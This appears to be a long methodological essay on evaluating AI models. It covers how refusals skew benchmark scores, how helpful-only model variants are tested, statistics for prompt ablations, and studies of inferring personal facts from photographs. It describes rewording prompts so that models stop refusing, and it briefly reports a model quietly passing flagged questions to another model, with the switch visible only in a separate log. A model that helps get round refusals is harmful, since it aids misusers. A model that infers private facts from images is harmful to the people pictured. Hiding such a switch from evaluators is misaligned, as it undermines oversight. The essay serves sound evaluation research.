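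GPT-5 outscores GPT-4o by almost three to one on all photographs but trails it by more than two to one on usable answers. GPT-4o's range is so wide that we can tell very little about its skill from the plain prompt. However, refusals can't explain Gemini's lead over Llama 4 Maverick, because the two models' ranges don't overlap.

In the Claude rows, the model gave less than half as many usable answers with reasoning on, but a larger share of them were right. Overall accuracy still fell, so someone studying the effect of reasoning could mistake refusals for a loss of skill.

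Luo and colleagues also combine willingness and skill in one number, GLARE, which estimates how many bits of information a model's output gives about a location:

GLARE = 100 × [H + v × log₂(L / (π × median error × mean error))]

Here v is the verifiable response rate, L is the Earth's land area, and H, which is at most 1 bit, accounts for what the pattern of answering and not answering might reveal. The logarithm measures how far an answer narrows the search. It comes to about 25.8 bits for GPT-4o, whose median error was 0.40 km, and 19.9 bits for GPT-5, whose median error was 4.35 km. Multiplying by v gives GPT-5 a score of 1,634 and GPT-4o a score of 390. The score is a reasonable measure of how much a plain question exposes, but it understates the skill of a model that rarely answers.

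### Models may answer the easy cases

GPT-4o's 46.6% would be a fair estimate for the photographs it did not answer only if those it did answer were a random sample. That is doubtful, because the reasoning models' precise accuracy was about 11 points lower for photographs of private homes and gardens than for photographs of a person in a public place. A model that declines to locate homes therefore skips harder photographs, even if privacy is its only reason for declining.

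In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues tested four models without built-in reasoning. They split the photographs for each model by whether it had given a usable answer to the plain prompt. They then gave the models a chain-of-thought prompt, which asked them to reason about visual clues before answering.

GPT-4o's plain-prompt accuracy on the photographs it answered is 60.00% in this experiment but 46.6% in the main results. Both percentages fit 27 precise answers, out of 45 usable answers here and 58 in the main results, so the two tables seem to cover different sets of photographs. (The main results also fit a total of about 450 photographs rather than 500, probably because the researchers analysed 46 pictures of reflections separately.) With so few answers, either percentage is uncertain by 13 points or more in each direction.

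For top guesses, the paper reports that the chain-of-thought prompt raised precise accuracy by an average of 4.91 points on photographs the models had already answered and 11.17 points on those they had not. The models kept answering nearly every photograph in the first group, so that gain mostly reflects better answers. The second group contains only photographs for which the plain prompt produced no usable answer, so accuracy there starts at zero and can't fall. It would rise even if the new prompt made the models more willing to answer without improving their skill.

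The 11.17 figure itself is also doubtful, because the four gains listed for the second group (2.78, 11.60, 3.89 and 3.82 points) average 5.5. By that average, the second group gained hardly more than the first.

The next table compares the models' accuracy when they answered the plain prompt, calculated from the main results, with how they did on the photographs they had left unanswered.

| Model | Plain prompt: precise, usable answers only | Unanswered photographs: usable answers with chain of thought | Unanswered photographs: precise | Unanswered photographs: precise, usable answers only |
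|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 73.80% | 11.60% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22.0% | 94.02% | 3.89% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.8% | 84.71% | 3.82% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.6% | 100.00% | 2.78% | 2.8% |

All four models were much less accurate on the photographs they had first left unanswered, even with a prompt that generally helped. (GPT-4.1's last figure is consistent with one precise answer out of 36.) This is good evidence that the models had been answering the easier photographs.

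The result also narrows the range for GPT-4o. The model located 6.03% of all photographs with the plain prompt, and 11.60% of the remaining 87.05% adds 10.1 points, for a total of about 16%. About 23% of the photographs still have no usable answer, so GPT-4o's range is about 16% to 39%, compared with 17% to 39% for GPT-5. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o's estimate combines two prompts and two tables that don't fully agree, while GPT-5 got only the plain prompt. But neither the threefold lead for GPT-5 nor the twofold lead for GPT-4o seems to describe the difference in skill well.

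### What counts as a refusal

The easiest remedy is to report the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered questions next to the overall score. This requires a rule for recognising refusals, and evaluators use different rules. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses a judge model to sort replies into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The two kinds of compliance need separate classes because a model can accept a request and still give a useless reply.

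Partial refusals cause most of the disagreement about what counts as a refusal. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its judge to count a partial answer as compliance if it includes harmful details. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, counts a partial answer as a refusal if the model cites safety concerns. The same set of replies could therefore have a higher refusal rate under SecureBio's rule.

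Some refusals contain the right answer. When SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, the model sometimes declined a protein-design task and then gave a correct solution as part of a supposedly safer alternative. In one task, the model earned marks even though every run contained a refusal statement. On several tasks, raw accuracy was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, which can only happen if some refusals earn marks. A + r then counts some runs twice, so the evaluator has to subtract the marks earned in refusals before adding r.

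Marking every missing answer wrong can still be the right choice. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, marks refusals and unreadable answers wrong because a licensing exam measures correct answers, not the ability to choose which questions to answer. But the rule also penalises good judgement. When the researchers removed the images from some questions, a few replies from GPT-5 models left the answer blank and explained that the figure was missing. Those replies were neither safety refusals nor signs of medical ignorance.

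A refusal may also be invisible in the reply. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 flagged some science questions as cybersecurity or biology and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8 during a test. The switch appeared only in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who saved just the replies would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers and recorded no refusal. Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself, and at or near the top when Opus 4.8's answers were included.

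### How developers score refusals

Developers publish safety and capability tests in *system cards*, reports that accompany a model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the upper limit, A + r, for biology tests. It reports the raw score and a second score that counts both refusals and *safe completions*, which answer only the harmless part of a request, as successes. The table gives both scores with the level of expert performance that OpenAI uses as a warning threshold. The accuracy on answered questions is calculated from the two scores, assuming that refusals earned nothing in the raw score.

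| Test | Raw score | Answered questions only | Refusals counted as right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |

How refusals are counted affects whether Astra reaches the threshold only on the first test, which has 60 four-option questions about laboratory know-how that is hard to find in writing. The scores are consistent with 38 right answers and 16 refusals. The threshold is 48 right answers, so Astra would have needed 10 of the 16 it refused. Blind guessing would have added about four, and answering at the accuracy it had on the other questions would have added about 14. The photograph results are a reason to expect fewer than 14, if Astra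 tended to refuse the harder questions, but the scores aren't enough to tell whether it would have reached 10. OpenAI treats the model as above the threshold, which is sensible when missing a capability is the greater danger.

On ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in published laboratory procedures, the upper limit is still below the threshold, so refusals can't account for the shortfall. Better elicitation might have reduced it, though.

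The upper limit is a poor measure of progress because it rises when a model refuses more. A model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI says that Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes very large jumps in the reported scores mostly to safety training.

SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out, which gives s. Its result for Astra on the virology test was 57.8%, between OpenAI's raw and upper figures, although SecureBio tested a pre-release version. Leaving refusals out works well when they are few but can otherwise give odd rankings. On a test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 scored higher than the pre-release GPT-5.5 when refusals were left out, but Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.5 had refused 0.1%. To warn readers, SecureBio plots a result as a transparent point when the model refused more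 than 25% of a test.

OpenAI's card gives a single score for each cybersecurity test, without adjusting for refusals. Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and readers can't tell whether refusals contributed to the 12 failures. Refusals can't have lowered Astra's score on ExploitBench, which was 100%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, though Mythos has looser safeguards. Anthropic tests Fable to see what ordinary users would experience and Mythos to measure underlying capability, and states which one it used. Testing Mythos avoids many refusals but not all. Mythos still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so a low score on a hazardous task may partly reflect refusals.

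### Rewording the request

Evaluators can sometimes lower the refusal rate by changing the wording or just the answer format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that models refused many open-ended questions that they had answered correctly as multiple choice.

Anyone who can write a prompt can try a new one, so this method is useful to outside researchers and relevant to what a misuser could do. However, a new prompt rarely changes only the model's willingness to answer. Answer options give the model information and let it guess, and a chain-of-thought prompt may improve its reasoning. Comparing accuracy only on questions the model answered under both prompts removes most of the effect of willingness, but it provides little information about the questions the model refused under the original prompt. The same problem affects the 20.6% and 77.6% figures in Tömekçe and colleagues'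 photograph study, because GPT-4V refused some of the plain questions.

If the model still refuses after the rewording, its skill remains unknown. Publishing the wordings that avoid a refusal may help people who want to misuse the model, so evaluators may have to describe them only in general terms, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

### Versions trained without refusals

Developers can avoid most of these problems by testing a *helpful-only* version of the model, which they train to follow requests without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. If this version fails a task, the reason is much more likely to be inability. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused to run an influence campaign. The refusals did not show whether the model could run one autonomously, but Anthropic also reported that the helpful-only version fell well short of the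 skill needed.

Two months later, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 did score within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models.

Developers have also used such versions in experiments with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. If the model had kept refusing, a small difference between the groups would have been hard to interpret.

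A helpful-only version can differ from the released model in skill as well as in how often it refuses, because it is trained differently. OpenAI used one for its tests of the most dangerous biological capabilities. It scored lower than the regular Astra model at predicting how mutations affect a human protein (0.35 vs. 0.40) but higher at predicting which coronaviruses can enter cells (0.45 vs. 0.42). Differences this small may be noise. OpenAI reported the higher of the two scores for the protein test, which is a sensible precaution when either version might understate what the model can do.

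The main drawback of testing helpful-only models is that outside evaluators depend on the developer for access, because they can't remove the safety training from a closed model themselves. Anthropic gives external testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and SecureBio received a helpful-only version of Astra. Helpful-only versions are also more dangerous if they leak, which is a reason to limit who can use them. Ordinary users will never have these versions, so testing them shows what the model could do without refusals, not how often the released product would help someone who asked.

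## Designing a prompt ablation and reading its results

An evaluator who compares two prompts that differ in several ways can't tell which difference changed the score. A prompt ablation narrows this down by changing or removing parts of a prompt while the model, the questions and the scoring stay fixed.

### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator first fixes everything outside the prompt, including the model and its settings, the questions and the scoring rule. Hosted models can change without notice, so alternating between prompts is safer than finishing one before starting the next.

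The next step is to list the parts of the prompt, which might include a role for the model, a task description, an instruction to reason, solved examples and a required answer format. Removing a part also shortens the prompt. If length might matter, the evaluator can replace the part with neutral text, much as Wei and colleagues used rows of dots to test whether extra tokens alone would improve performance.

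It is hard to guess which changes will matter. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis et al., 2025) used nine rewordings of each of 11,469 questions to test ways of predicting which versions a model would answer correctly. On one set of trivia questions, a trained classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with about 55% for always predicting failure. A Llama model asked about its own chances almost always predicted that it would succeed.

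The simplest design changes one part of the prompt at a time, but the measured effect can depend on the prompt you start from. Here are invented scores for four prompts.

| | No format instruction | Format instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning instruction | 40% | 45% |
| Reasoning instruction | 50% | 70% |

Adding the reasoning instruction to the bare prompt raises the score by 10 points, while removing it from the full prompt lowers the score by 25. The effects differ because the reasoning instruction interacts with the format instruction. The extractor may be able to find the answer in a long response only when the format is fixed. Adding up the gains from testing each instruction alone on the bare prompt would predict 55% for the full prompt, which is 15 points too low.

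Testing every combination of parts, called crossing them, reveals such interactions. But this takes 16 prompts for four parts and 1,024 for ten, so evaluators usually cross only the parts they suspect of interacting. The reasoning instruction and the answer format are an obvious pair to cross, since Manik and Wang's prompts encouraged reasoning but then allowed only the answer.

A claim about reasoning instructions in general needs several wordings of each prompt version. One wording of each is enough if the conclusion is only about those exact prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats rewordings with the same meaning as a random sample of the prompts an evaluator might have written. A switch from direct answers to chain of thought should be a separate factor in the design, because it can change how software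 reads the answers and even what the test measures.

Before running anything, the evaluator should split the questions into a development set for trying out prompts and a held-out set for the reported scores.

### What more questions, prompts and repeats can achieve

Suppose an evaluator tests P wordings on N questions, with R answers to each combination, and takes the mean score. A simplified version of Messing's formula gives the variance of that mean:

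variance = question variance / N + prompt variance / P + interaction / (N × P) + sampling noise / (N × P × R)

Question variance arises because some questions are harder than others, and prompt variance arises because some wordings work better on average. The interaction term covers wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. Sampling noise is the variation between answers to the same question under the same prompt.

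The prompt variance is not divided by N, so adding questions does not reduce it. The table shows the effect with invented variances of 0.12 for questions, 0.0009 for prompts, 0.03 for the interaction and 0.04 for sampling. A prompt variance of 0.0009 means the wordings' true average scores have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Questions | Prompts | Repeats | Total answers | Standard error of the mean |
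|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 3.6 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 3.1 points |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 5,000 | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 5,000 | 1.9 points |

With one prompt, the standard error can't fall below 3 points. The usual calculation leaves out prompt variance and would give 0.6 points for the 5,000 questions, so it understates the error most when the dataset is largest. Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Intervals from a single judge model with a single prompt should have contained the true value 95% of the time. They came reasonably close with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained it only 78% of the time.

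Published estimates of how much prompts matter are hard to compare because they use different measures of variance. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, Messing found that prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the mean score, with four wordings scoring between 83.9% and 85.3%. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, attribute up to half of a model's variance to rewordings, typing errors and similar changes. They measured the variance of single answers and ran each prompt once, so their prompt share also includes the interaction and the sampling noise, and they call it an upper bound. In the invented example, prompts account for 37% of the variance by their measure. The variance from prompts alone is only 0.5% of the variance of a single answer in that example, but it is 96% of the variance of the mean with one prompt and 5,000 questions.

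The estimate also depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU wording because it did not ask for a letter and many responses were cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. Estimating the variances from a small pilot with the evaluator's own prompts, as Messing recommends, is therefore better than borrowing them from another study.

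Repeats reduce only the sampling noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which question difficulty is spread evenly. In that case, two answers per question cut the variance of the mean by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. On a real coding benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that stable differences between questions made up 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model, so repeats could remove at most 41% of it for one model and 5% for another.

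Sampling many answers to each question helps more when an evaluator compares two prompts on the same questions, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant if the evaluator treats the two averages as coming from different questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same arithmetic applies to comparing two prompts.

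Miller's planning formula shows when to stop adding repeats. Under plausible assumptions about the variances, a test with 198 questions and one answer to each has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13.2 points. With ten answers to each question, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of 7.5 points. Unlimited repeats would only lower this to 6.6 points, so detecting a smaller difference that reliably takes more questions.

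Recent studies differ on how many repeats to run. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) uses about 100 per prompt for data science tasks, while *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends continuing until the estimate reaches a precision the evaluator chose in advance or the budget runs out. The second rule wastes less money. But the target has to be the width of the confidence interval, because an evaluator who stops as soon as a difference looks significant will find too many false differences.

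Setting the temperature to zero is not a substitute for repeats. The model may then always answer correctly a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always miss one it used to get right 40% of the time. This turns the noise within each question into variance between questions, which repeats can't reduce. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the smallest variance that repeats could achieve.

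Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage, also provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test.

### Comparing two prompts question by question

Suppose a new prompt gets 9 more questions right than the old one on a 200-question test, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. Here are two invented cases.

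| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right now | 30 | 10 |
| Right before, wrong now | 21 | 1 |
| p-value | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 95% interval for the gain | −2.5 to 11.5 points | 1.3 to 7.7 points |

McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result changed. If the prompts are equally good, each of these is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. In case B, 11 tosses can come out in 2,048 ways, and 12 of those have at least ten gains. Another 12 have at least ten losses, so the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 is 24/2,048, or about 1%. In case A, with 51 tosses, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 21 is about 26%.

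The total scores are the same in both cases, so a report that gives only totals doesn't show the difference. If the scores were 60% and 64.5%, an evaluator who treated them as results from separate sets of questions would get an interval of about 9.5 points either side of the gain and miss the effect in case B. Reports should therefore include the number of questions gained and lost.

McNemar's test uses one answer per question from each prompt. If the model answers each question several times under each prompt, the evaluator can average the scores for each question under each prompt, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error of these differences across questions, as Miller recommends. Treating 100 answers to each of 198 questions as 19,800 independent results would greatly overstate the evidence.

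It also helps to run one of the prompts twice. If the answers to 40 of the 200 questions change between two identical runs, most of the 51 changes in case A are probably not due to the new prompt. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) measures instability by the flip rate, the share of answers that change when the prompt is reworded. In its tests on medical records, more accurate models and prompts did not always have lower flip rates, so measuring accuracy can't replace this check.

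An ablation that tests many parts of a prompt also needs a stricter threshold for significance. If ten parts have no effect and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. A simple but cautious fix is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% here.

### When "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

In case A, the interval for the new prompt's effect runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 11.5, and a gain that large would matter a great deal in most evaluations. The p-value of 0.26 therefore does not show that the new prompt made no difference.

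To show that a change has no practical effect, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, which Ku used for the LSAT prompts. The evaluator decides in advance how large a difference would be negligible, say 2 points, then tests separately whether the data rule out a loss of at least that size and a gain of at least that size. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the prompts are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2.

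A difference can be both statistically significant and negligible. A gain of 0.8 points with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 1.3 is probably real but too small to matter under a 2-point margin. Case A is neither significant nor equivalent, so the experiment was too small to establish either a difference or equivalence.

Showing that two prompts are equivalent often takes more questions than evaluators expect. If a quarter of the answers switch between right and wrong when the prompt changes, as in case A, the evaluator needs about 1,700 questions to establish equivalence within 2 points, even if gains and losses balance exactly. About 370 are enough if only 5.5% switch, as in case B.

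### One hundred answers to each question

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) used repeated trials to show how an ablation's result can depend on the standard for a correct answer. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond 100 times each, using four prompts at temperature zero. The baseline prompt ended with an instruction to give the answer in a set sentence, and the "unformatted" prompt omitted that instruction. The other two began with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

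The table shows how much higher the share of questions that met each standard was with the format instruction, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Standard for each question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right all 100 times | 8.6 points (4.0 to 13.6) | 12.1 points (5.6 to 18.2) |
| Right at least 90 times | 5.6 points (0.0 to 11.1) | 10.1 points (4.0 to 16.2) |
| Right at least 51 times | 1.5 points (−4.5 to 7.6) | −1.5 points (−7.6 to 4.0) |

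Without the instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o always got right fell by 8.6 points, but the share it got right most of the time did not clearly change. An evaluator who needs reliable answers would keep the instruction, while one who plans to take a majority vote has no clear reason to.

The majority result does not show that the instruction is irrelevant there. Its 90% interval would run from about −3.6 to 6.6 points, too wide to establish equivalence even within 5 points. Establishing equivalence within 2 points would take roughly 1,300 similar questions, and even then the measured difference would have to be close to zero.

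The loss under the strictest standard may come partly from scoring errors. If an extractor missed 1% of correct answers at random, a question the model always answered correctly would have only a 37% chance of being marked correct all 100 times, while the majority result would hardly change. The report does not explain how the researchers extracted answers from unformatted replies, so the model may have been more consistent than its score suggests.

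Meincke and colleagues also make a misleading comparison when they note that the share of questions GPT-4o got right every time was only about 5 points above the 25% expected from guessing. That 25% is the expected score for one guess per question. Someone who guessed 100 times per question would almost never get all 100 right, so getting about 30% of the questions right every time is far better than chance.

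The polite and commanding prompts gave similar overall results but had large effects on single questions. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points between the two prompts on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These are the most extreme of 198 questions, and the researchers did not correct for that, but with 100 answers per prompt, differences this large are very unlikely to be chance. The gains and losses mostly cancel in the average, so the prompt variance is small even though the interaction term is large.

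### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

Evaluators who try several prompts often report the highest score, which tends to be too high even if all the prompts are equally good. Suppose five prompts all have a true accuracy of 75% and the evaluator tests each on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.94 points. The highest of five independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, or about 2.3 points too high. With 20 prompts the bias is 3.6 points, and with 100 it is 4.9.

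The bias is smaller when all the prompts are tested on the same questions, as they should be. An unusually easy set of questions then raises all five scores together, so only the interaction and the sampling noise can make them differ. With the invented variances from the earlier example, using the same questions reduces the bias for five prompts from 2.3 points to 1.4.

Picking the worst prompt causes the opposite error. Romanou and colleagues report that typos and other changes to words lowered GPT-5's score, with minimal reasoning, by an average of 9.3 points over six benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5. They used the most harmful of several changes for each benchmark, so these figures exaggerate the typical loss. Chance has probably inflated them further.

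The held-out set removes this bias only if the evaluator does not revise the prompt after seeing the held-out score, because revising it makes those questions part of the development set. The held-out score is also the better estimate of what a misuser could achieve, because a misuser has to choose a prompt before knowing how well it will work on new cases.

The prompt that scores best can change from one sample of questions to another, even if the final score comes from fresh questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 prompts on three small open models, using five random samples of questions from each of two benchmarks. With samples of 200 questions, no prompt came first in more than three of the five samples. For one model on MMLU, a different prompt won in each sample. This matters little if the leading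 prompts are nearly equal, but it is a good reason not to attribute a prompt's win to its wording.

Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its mean score minus a penalty for how much the score varies between samples. Their results don't show a clear advantage over choosing the prompt with the highest mean. In 18 comparisons, the penalty led to a better average score six times, a worse one four times and the same one eight times.

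A single split into development and held-out questions leaves fewer questions for each purpose, and the result depends on which questions land in which set. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method that uses many splits. After the prompt search, the evaluator freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a new pool of questions. Each split uses one part of the pool to weight the prompts and the other to score them with those weights. SIREN averages the results and calculates an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the choice of prompts as well as in the scores.

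In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a setting that gives a prompt with 80% accuracy a weight of 52.5% and one with 70% accuracy a weight of 47.5%. The estimate is therefore close to the shortlist's average and does not show the accuracy someone would get by always using the best prompt. Lowering the setting τ puts more weight on the best prompt, but the mathematical guarantees do not cover picking only that prompt. An ordinary held-out test is easier to interpret for someone who plans to do that.

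### Estimating performance over many prompts

Reporting results over a set of prompts avoids having to pick one. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, collected about 5,000 rewordings of task instructions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. They recommend the average over prompts for developers who want to describe a model's general performance, and the maximum for a company that will build one fixed prompt into a product.

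The maximum and the average can be far apart. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best instruction and 17% on average. A third summary, for products that put a model to many uses, multiplies the maximum by one minus the gap between the maximum and the average. For Falcon-7B this gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. Models score higher on this measure if they are both capable and consistent, but the balance between capability and consistency is arbitrary, so it is more informative to report the maximum and the average separately.

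The maximum is also subject to selection bias. In one benchmark, Mizrahi and colleagues tested about 240 instructions per task on 100 examples. If all 240 had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 14 points too high. They advise developers to check the chosen prompt on new examples. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models on ten simple language tasks, they compared the original instructions for each task with the best rewording they found. The difference was significant by McNemar's test in 26 of the 40 cases. They chose the best rewording from ten finalists using the same examples that gave its score, so some of the 26 significant differences may be due to that choice.

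Estimating the average takes far fewer answers. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each example a randomly chosen instruction instead of running every instruction on every example. In the invented example, 500 answers would give a standard error of about 2.0 points if 100 wordings were spread evenly over the 500 questions, compared with 3.6 if every question used the same wording.

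PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates the whole distribution of scores over a given set of prompts, whereas FormatSpread searches only for its two ends. The evaluator tests a small, balanced sample of prompt–question pairs, so that each prompt and each question appears about equally often. A statistical model borrowed from school testing then fills in the rest. In its simplest form, each prompt has a quality θ and each question a difficulty β:

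probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

If a prompt's quality rises from 1 to 1.5, the chance of a correct answer rises from 73% to 82% on a question of difficulty 0, and from 27% to 38% on one of difficulty 2. PromptEval fits the quality and difficulty values to the observed answers, then predicts the missing answers and calculates a score for each prompt. The median score describes a typical prompt, the 95th percentile what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5th percentile what an inexperienced user might get.

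On MMLU, PromptEval estimated these percentiles across 100 prompts using about as many answers as two ordinary single-prompt runs. Percentiles near the extremes needed more data than the median. That is a drawback for safety evaluators, who usually care most about the upper end.

The formula also assumes that a better prompt is better for every question. The GPQA results contradict this, since the polite prompt greatly helped on some questions and hurt on others. The average for each prompt may still be accurate, but the predictions for single questions are not reliable enough for McNemar's test or for counting gains and losses.

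Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models with all 100 prompts on MMLU. Within a single subject, most models' best and worst prompts differed by about 10 points on average, but the differences were small over the whole test, and Llama-3-70B came first with every prompt. Chance may explain much of the gap within subjects. MMLU has about 250 questions per subject. With the invented variances, the best and worst of 100 equally good prompts would differ by about 8 points on 250 questions and about 1 point on all 14,000.

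## A prompt ablation on inferring personal facts from photographs

Tömekçe and colleagues raised GPT-4V's score on the same photographs from 20.6% to 77.6% by changing the prompt twice. The first change brought nearly all of the gain and cut refusals from more than half of the questions to almost none. But the drop in refusals can't explain the whole gain, and the experiment doesn't show how much written reasoning contributed.

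### An earlier test on text

The photograph study builds on an earlier study of privacy inference, which means working out personal facts from text or images that don't state them. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected public comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled the users for age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, home and place of birth. A typical clue is a complaint about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The researchers tested nine models on the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of them, and one of its first three was right for 95.2%.

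All nine models got the same template, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and then three guesses. Staab and colleagues did not compare it with a plainer question, so we cannot tell from the 85.5% result whether the reasoning helped. OpenAI's models refused none of the requests, but the template included wording of the kind that Tömekçe and colleagues later used to avoid refusals. The models might have refused more often if asked a plain question.

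One experiment changed both the prompt and the comments. Commercial software removed names, places, dates and similar details from the comments, and the researchers rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's request) to tell GPT-4 that details were missing. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring where people lived fell from about 86% to about 55%. If the new instructions helped the model, removing the details alone would have lowered accuracy by more than about 31 points.

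### What the photograph test measures

Tömekçe and colleagues also took their material from Reddit, but chose photographs that mostly show rooms, desks, food or streets. Only 54 of their 554 labels come from images that show any part of a person. In one example, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, recognised a football team's logo in a student's room and inferred that the student lived in Wisconsin.

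The researchers labelled the photographs themselves. They could search the web, but could not look at anything else the person had posted. Afterwards they read the person's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. They kept labels that the comments neither confirmed nor contradicted, so some reference answers may be wrong. They also left out every fact they could not infer. The 77.6% is therefore how often GPT-4V agreed with the researchers on facts they had worked out, not the chance that it will learn a given fact about someone from an ordinary photograph.

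Each model got one question at a time, about one attribute of one photograph. The table gives the scoring rules and the results for GPT-4V, Google's Gemini-Pro and CogAgent-VQA, which did best of the five open models.

| Attribute | Labels | What counts as right | GPT-4V | CogAgent-VQA | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | Same category | 94.5% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| Place of the photograph | 92 | At least the right country | 79.3% | 63.0% | 87.0% |
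| Age | 82 | A range that overlaps the label's by more than half | 74.4% | 67.1% | 56.1% |
| Income | 82 | Same bracket | 46.3% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Home | 77 | At least the right country | 87.0% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Education | 36 | Same level | 77.8% | 52.8% | 63.9% |
| Occupation | 31 | Same or nearly the same job | 77.4% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Marital status | 26 | Partner or no partner | 69.2% | 61.5% | 26.9% |
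| All | 554 | | 77.6% | 66.4% | 60.8% |

The scoring rule for places is lenient, so when the label named a city or state, GPT-4V's answer still counted as correct if it gave only the right country. Under this rule, GPT-4V scored 87.0% on where people lived and 79.3% on where the photograph was taken, but its answers were precise only 58.4% and 34.8% of the time, respectively. Requiring precision on both attributes would remove 63 of its 430 correct answers and lower its overall score to about 66%.

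Even so, GPT-4V's speed and low price are a concern. The researchers needed about 40 hours to label the photographs, while the model answered all the questions in five minutes for $12.

### How much of the gain came from refusals

GPT-4V answered the questions under three prompts. The second and third included wording meant to avoid refusals, but they also differed from the plain question in other ways.

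| | Plain question | Second prompt | Final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording meant to avoid refusals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Written inference before the guess | Not requested | Requested | Requested |
| Three guesses in a fixed format | No | Yes | Yes |
| Step-by-step instruction and hints | No | No | Yes |
| System prompt | Standard | Standard | Longer |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 54.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
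| Accuracy | 20.6% | 76.0% | 77.6% |

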